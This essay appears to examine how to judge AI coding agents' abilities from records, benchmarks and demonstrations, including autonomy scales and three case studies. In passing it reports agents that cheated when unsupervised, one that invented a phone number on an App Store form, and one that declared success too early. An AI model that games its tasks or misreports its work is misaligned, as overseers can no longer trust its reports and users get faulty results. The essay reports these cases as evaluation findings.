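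Both columns come from the same data, so agents improved a lot on long tasks while their 80% length changed little. The same can happen to METR's 80% horizons, because progress on long tasks flattens the fitted curve. Two points also can't show whether the curve is right, and 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in the table. Naam's claim that real-world ability is growing slowly therefore holds for one demanding level of reliability, not for the agents in general. But that is the level that matters to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it afterward.

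#### What people choose to delegate

The best reply to Naam is that a company's records reflect which tasks its employees choose to give agents, as well as how capable the agents are. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers at OpenAI had run at least four agents at the same time. A failed attempt takes very little of a researcher's attention, so it makes sense to try a task even when the agent will probably fail. When the models improve, people give them harder work, so the success rate can stay about the same for months while the agents get much better.

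Researchers' choice of tasks can also make the records look too good, because they learn which tasks agents are bad at and may stop delegating them. OpenAI's warning about the changing mix covers both this and the opposite effect, but its figures can't show which is stronger.

Records also lag behind the newest models. OpenAI's data end in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, on the same day as the report. This lag can explain only a little, because researchers at an AI company often use its models before anyone else.

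The difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work explains more, as Naam himself argues. A researcher's request may leave out much of what matters and depend on internal systems that have recently changed.

The records and the benchmarks agree on the basic pattern. Anthropic's *Economic Research*, which studies how people use Claude, also finds that Claude succeeds at most tasks but fails more often on those that would take a person longer. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Success rates by task length from Anthropic would show whether the 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google are typical or mostly reflect how those two companies' researchers use their agents.

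## How much a demonstration proves about autonomy

Few people can run a trial or read an AI company's records, so most judge coding agents by demonstrations. It helps to have a way to estimate how much a given demonstration should change their minds.

A demonstration is evidence of an ability to the extent that a system without that ability would be unlikely to produce it. For example, a program that prints "Hello world" proves almost nothing, because very weak models can write one.

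Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a system builds a working game 80% of the time or only 5% of the time, and considers both equally likely. The presenter announces a single attempt in advance, and it works. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(success | strong system) / P(success | weak system)

The ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16. Even odds become 16 to 1, so the viewer should be 94% confident that the system is the strong one.

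Now suppose the presenter makes 40 attempts and posts only the best, without mentioning the others. The video could look exactly like one from a single attempt. The strong system is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the weak system also has an 87% chance of doing so (1 − 0.95^40). The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.15, so a viewer who started at even odds would move to only 53% in favor of the strong system.

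| Attempts behind the video | Strong system succeeds at least once | Weak system succeeds at least once | Ratio | Confidence in the strong system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 7 | 87% |
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 40 | 100% | 87% | 1.15 | 53% |

Viewers usually don't know how many attempts were made. If 1 attempt and 40 attempts seem equally likely, the ratio is about 2 and the confidence is 66%, which is closer to the figure for 40 attempts than to the figure for 1.

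This can happen even if everybody is honest. If 40 people each try once and only those with a working game post it, viewers still see the best of 40 attempts.

### Questions to ask about a demonstration

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented demonstration, which makes it a useful example for most of these questions. The researchers had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

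#### How many attempts were there?

The table above shows why the first question is how many attempts were made. Knowing the number of attempts can even reverse the conclusion. One success in 40 attempts would be strong evidence that the system is the weak one, since the strong one should succeed about 32 times.

How much a demonstration proves also depends on the practice runs before it. Kapoor and colleagues used two, both stopped before the app reached Apple, to fix problems in their setup. The agent then succeeded on the one real attempt. They recommend that people who publish a best result also report a success rate, or the rate per dollar spent, where they can afford to measure it.

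#### How much had the instruction already decided?

A system that can't design anything might still succeed if the instruction contains the whole design. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) published the two-sentence prompt from which Claude made a game called Tree Appreciator in one go. Willison chose the idea (spotting the differences between two trees) and the graphics library, and Claude did the rest.

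A short prompt isn't always a harder test than a detailed one. Success with a vague prompt is stronger evidence that the agent can plan, but weaker evidence that it can meet somebody's requirements.

#### What did people do during the run?

A few words from an expert can determine whether an agent succeeds. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues survey, Claude Code and Codex each tried to train a small model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both cheated when left alone, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. Someone who saw only the successful result could easily give the agent all the credit.

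The App Store run needed five interventions. Apple's rules or the team's own required some of them, and one followed a crash in the harness. Only one was the agent's fault, because it forgot where to find login details it had already received. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the harness for the crash was a judgement call, and readers can dispute that judgement only because the team reported it.

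#### What existing code or reference program was available?

An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular web framework, in about a week for roughly $1,100. The rebuilt version covered 94% of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers. But Next.js came with a large set of tests, and an existing tool called Vite supplied much of the functionality. The project is good evidence that an agent can rebuild software whose correct behavior is already defined, but much weaker evidence that it could have designed the framework.

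#### Who tested the result, and how?

Apple approved the breathing app even though its sound switch does nothing and the agent's App Store screenshots had obvious formatting errors. The agent had also invented a phone number for Apple's form, which the team discovered only from the logs.

Sometimes outsiders can't test anything. In November 2026 Alibaba showed three games made by its model Qwen4-Max, but Inc. Russia reports that the company released only short clips, without the source code or playable versions. The same article cites an October study, CEGame-Bench, in which agents often managed to build a game but could play their own games to the end in only 16% of trials. (Some of those games may have been fine and the agents just bad at playing them.)

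#### What did it cost?

A demonstration's cost shows who else could get the same result and limits how many attempts a presenter can choose from. The app cost only $25 in tokens to build, so 40 attempts would have cost $1,000. Forty attempts at Carlini's compiler would have cost about $800,000, so it is much less likely that many failed ones went unreported.

Published costs can be badly wrong. Kapoor and colleagues list the FastRender browser at about 3 billion tokens, or $10,000 to $50,000, but the single machine discussed in Willison's interview had already taken in more than four times that many tokens.

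#### Has anyone repeated it?

The best protection against selection is for someone else to repeat the demonstration, especially someone who would also publish a failure. This is easy for small projects if the prompt is published, but much harder for large ones. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that results can differ more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. They released their logs, so others can check their account of the run but can't tell from the logs whether a second run would succeed.

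### What an agent can do and what it may do

A company that says its agents worked for a week without human help is describing how much freedom the agents had. Published scales of autonomy help readers distinguish that freedom from the agents' ability.

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines from a distance, and the car industry has a well-known one for self-driving. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

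1. **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads, but asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for something risky.
5. **Observer:** the user can watch the agent or switch it off, and nothing else.

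Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent that must ask before every step is at a low level, while a poor one that people can only stop by switching it off is at level 5. Changing one setting could change the level of an agent building the to-do list site without affecting its ability to build it.

They also suggest measuring how much help an agent needs, which they call assisted evaluation. The agent first works alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a person gives it approvals, then advice, and so on until it reaches the target. If the target is 90% and the agent reaches 60% alone, 75% with approvals and 92% with advice, it is a level 3 agent. With a target of 50%, the same agent would be at level 5, so the level means little unless the tasks and the target are also stated.

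*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) uses a different scheme, with five levels based on who carries out tasks, who divides them up, who starts them, and who can change how people and AI work together. These distinctions are useful for describing coding agents, which now often divide up the work but rarely decide what to build.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role, and states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. By Feng and colleagues' definition, though, FastRender's agents were at level 5 during a run, because Lin could only stop them. The two claims can both be true because they use different definitions of "autonomous".

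Users may give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, a gap that Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang" in a February 2026 study. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

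Some of the overhang may be sensible caution. The argument that the overhang exists draws on METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but a failed METR task rarely does any damage, unlike a mistake in a company's customer database.

### The questions applied to three cases

The newest of the three cases is Saltline, a shooting game that runs in a web browser. Felix Rieseberg, a developer at Anthropic, published it on November 9, 2026, and reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had made it from a single prompt. ASCII.jp's *Fable 5.2凄すぎ！ コードだけで本格3Dゲームを生成、容量はわずか1.4MB* (2026) describes a rainy container port where the player fights drones and four-legged robots and shuts down three communication relays. The model made all the shapes, surfaces and sounds with code, and the whole game is one file of about 1.4 megabytes.

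The other two are FastRender and gotree, the toolkit that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost perfectly for MirrorCode.

| Question | Saltline | FastRender | gotree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | one reported | several failed designs before the week-long run | more than one |
| Instruction | 38 words | rewritten between runs | match an existing program exactly |
| People during the run | none reported | able only to stop it | none |
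| Existing material | none supplied | web standards and other people's libraries | the original program, its documentation and example tests |
| Testing | anyone can play it | outsiders ran it and read the code | hidden tests |
| Cost | about $550 | unclear | $251 |
| Repetition | the prompt is public | one person and one agent built a smaller browser | the benchmark now runs each task three times |

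All three belong at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but they support different senses of autonomy.

#### Saltline

In the prompt reproduced in *Разработчики игр напряглись* (2026), Rieseberg asked for a small first-person shooter with photorealistic graphics but didn't specify the setting, the enemies or the mission. The game is therefore good evidence that the model can choose its own steps and fill in a design. The model also chose some of what people would normally call the goal, though Rieseberg decided that the game should be a shooter.

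The evidence about checking is weaker. Rieseberg later spent about two hours adjusting the weapon, the sounds and how the game progresses, and the current public version includes those changes. The untouched version is also online and is the one to play when judging the model.

There may also have been more than one attempt. Rieseberg's post refers to testing "one-shot prompts", in the plural, and the prompt opens with a request to "also" build a shooter. This suggests that Saltline was one of several projects, and the others may have turned out worse. Forty secret attempts at this game seem unlikely at $550 and eight hours each, but many people at Anthropic were presumably trying out the new model.

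#### FastRender

Of the three, the browser is the best evidence that a large group of agents can recover from errors over a long run. The agents made about 10 million tool calls in a week and kept making progress even though parts of the project were usually broken. They also chose their own steps, including switching JavaScript off.

But the week-long run followed several earlier attempts. Lin began by repeatedly telling Claude Opus 4.5 to keep going, and it often announced success much too early. When he tried a group of equal agents sharing one file of tasks, 20 agents worked only as fast as one to three. He went through several more designs, and he told Willison that the browser and the system for running the agents had developed together. The run is therefore weaker evidence of how the same system would do on a completely different project. Lin writes that "taste, judgement, and direction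 came from humans".

The evidence that the agents could check their own work is poor, since the first version that outsiders tried didn't compile.

#### gotree

It hardly matters that this was one of the best runs, because a system that couldn't write such a program would never match 2,000 of 2,001 outputs by chance, however many times it tried. Epoch AI also publishes success rates that include the failures.

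The tests can't rule out the more serious alternative explanation, that the model is recalling programs it saw in training. Rein and the other MirrorCode developers nevertheless expect the measured ability to carry over to unseen programs.

The result is evidence that a model can choose its own steps, check its work against a given standard, and recover from errors over many hours. It is not evidence that a model can choose a goal or guess what a customer left out, because the original program already defines the goal and every requirement.

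### Believing too much and believing too little

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a launch video showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game. OpenAI had other evidence of Astra's abilities, but the video alone can't support the claim of AGI, because a system without general intelligence could easily do both tasks.

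People can make the same mistake on a smaller scale with a polished website. It is decent evidence that the agent can make good-looking pages, but it doesn't show whether the agent would notice a security hole or stop and ask when the request makes no sense, because a visitor would probably see the same page either way.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss an ability because the first demonstration went badly. In the example at the start, a single announced failure favours the weak system by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75 to 1. A viewer who began at even odds should then be 17% confident that the system is the strong one. A failure is weaker evidence than a success here, so after one of each, the viewer should be 77% confident in the strong system.

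The critic embedding-shapes had good reason to complain about the missing evidence for FastRender, which Cursor built with agents, but also called the code "AI slop" and doubted that the agents had tried to compile it. The broken build was weaker evidence than those last two criticisms implied, because Cursor had deliberately tolerated small errors.

Eleven days later, in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reviewed a working browser that the same blogger had built with one agent. Willison now expects a small team using AI to build a browser good enough for everyday use by 2029.

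### Does one success matter because it shows what is possible?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a demonstration can show what average scores can hide, such as what an agent could do with a bigger budget or a little help past an irrelevant obstacle. They also argue that a capability that works only under good conditions today may soon be common. Their app is an example, and they told Apple about it four weeks before publishing because agents might soon flood the App Store with submissions.

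The arithmetic supports part of this argument. Choosing the best attempt made the video of the game nearly worthless as evidence because even the weak system succeeded 5% of the time. Suppose instead that a system without the ability would succeed by luck once in 10,000 attempts. A system with the ability would then be about 250 times as likely to produce at least one success in 40 attempts. One success at something very difficult is therefore strong evidence that the system can do it, even if the presenter hid many failures, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

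How much that matters depends on who has to deal with the failures. The strong system needs 1.25 attempts per success on average, and the weak one needs 20. At $25 an attempt, a working app costs about $31 with the strong system and $500 with the weak one. A spammer might accept either price and leave Apple to reject the bad apps. A company with a reliable automatic test might too, since it could keep running the agent until something passed. But a small business that orders a payroll system from the weak agent will get 19 faulty ones for every good one, and may not be able to tell which one works.

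A first success also doesn't show how soon reliable success will follow. Improvement can be quick. Clark quotes the MirrorCode researchers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, succeeding only on simpler programs such as a calendar tool, while Opus 4.7 scored 56%. But Kapoor and colleagues cite other research in which agents' average accuracy improved rapidly and their reliability far more slowly. Apple was probably right to want the warning early, but the small business would do better to wait for a success rate.
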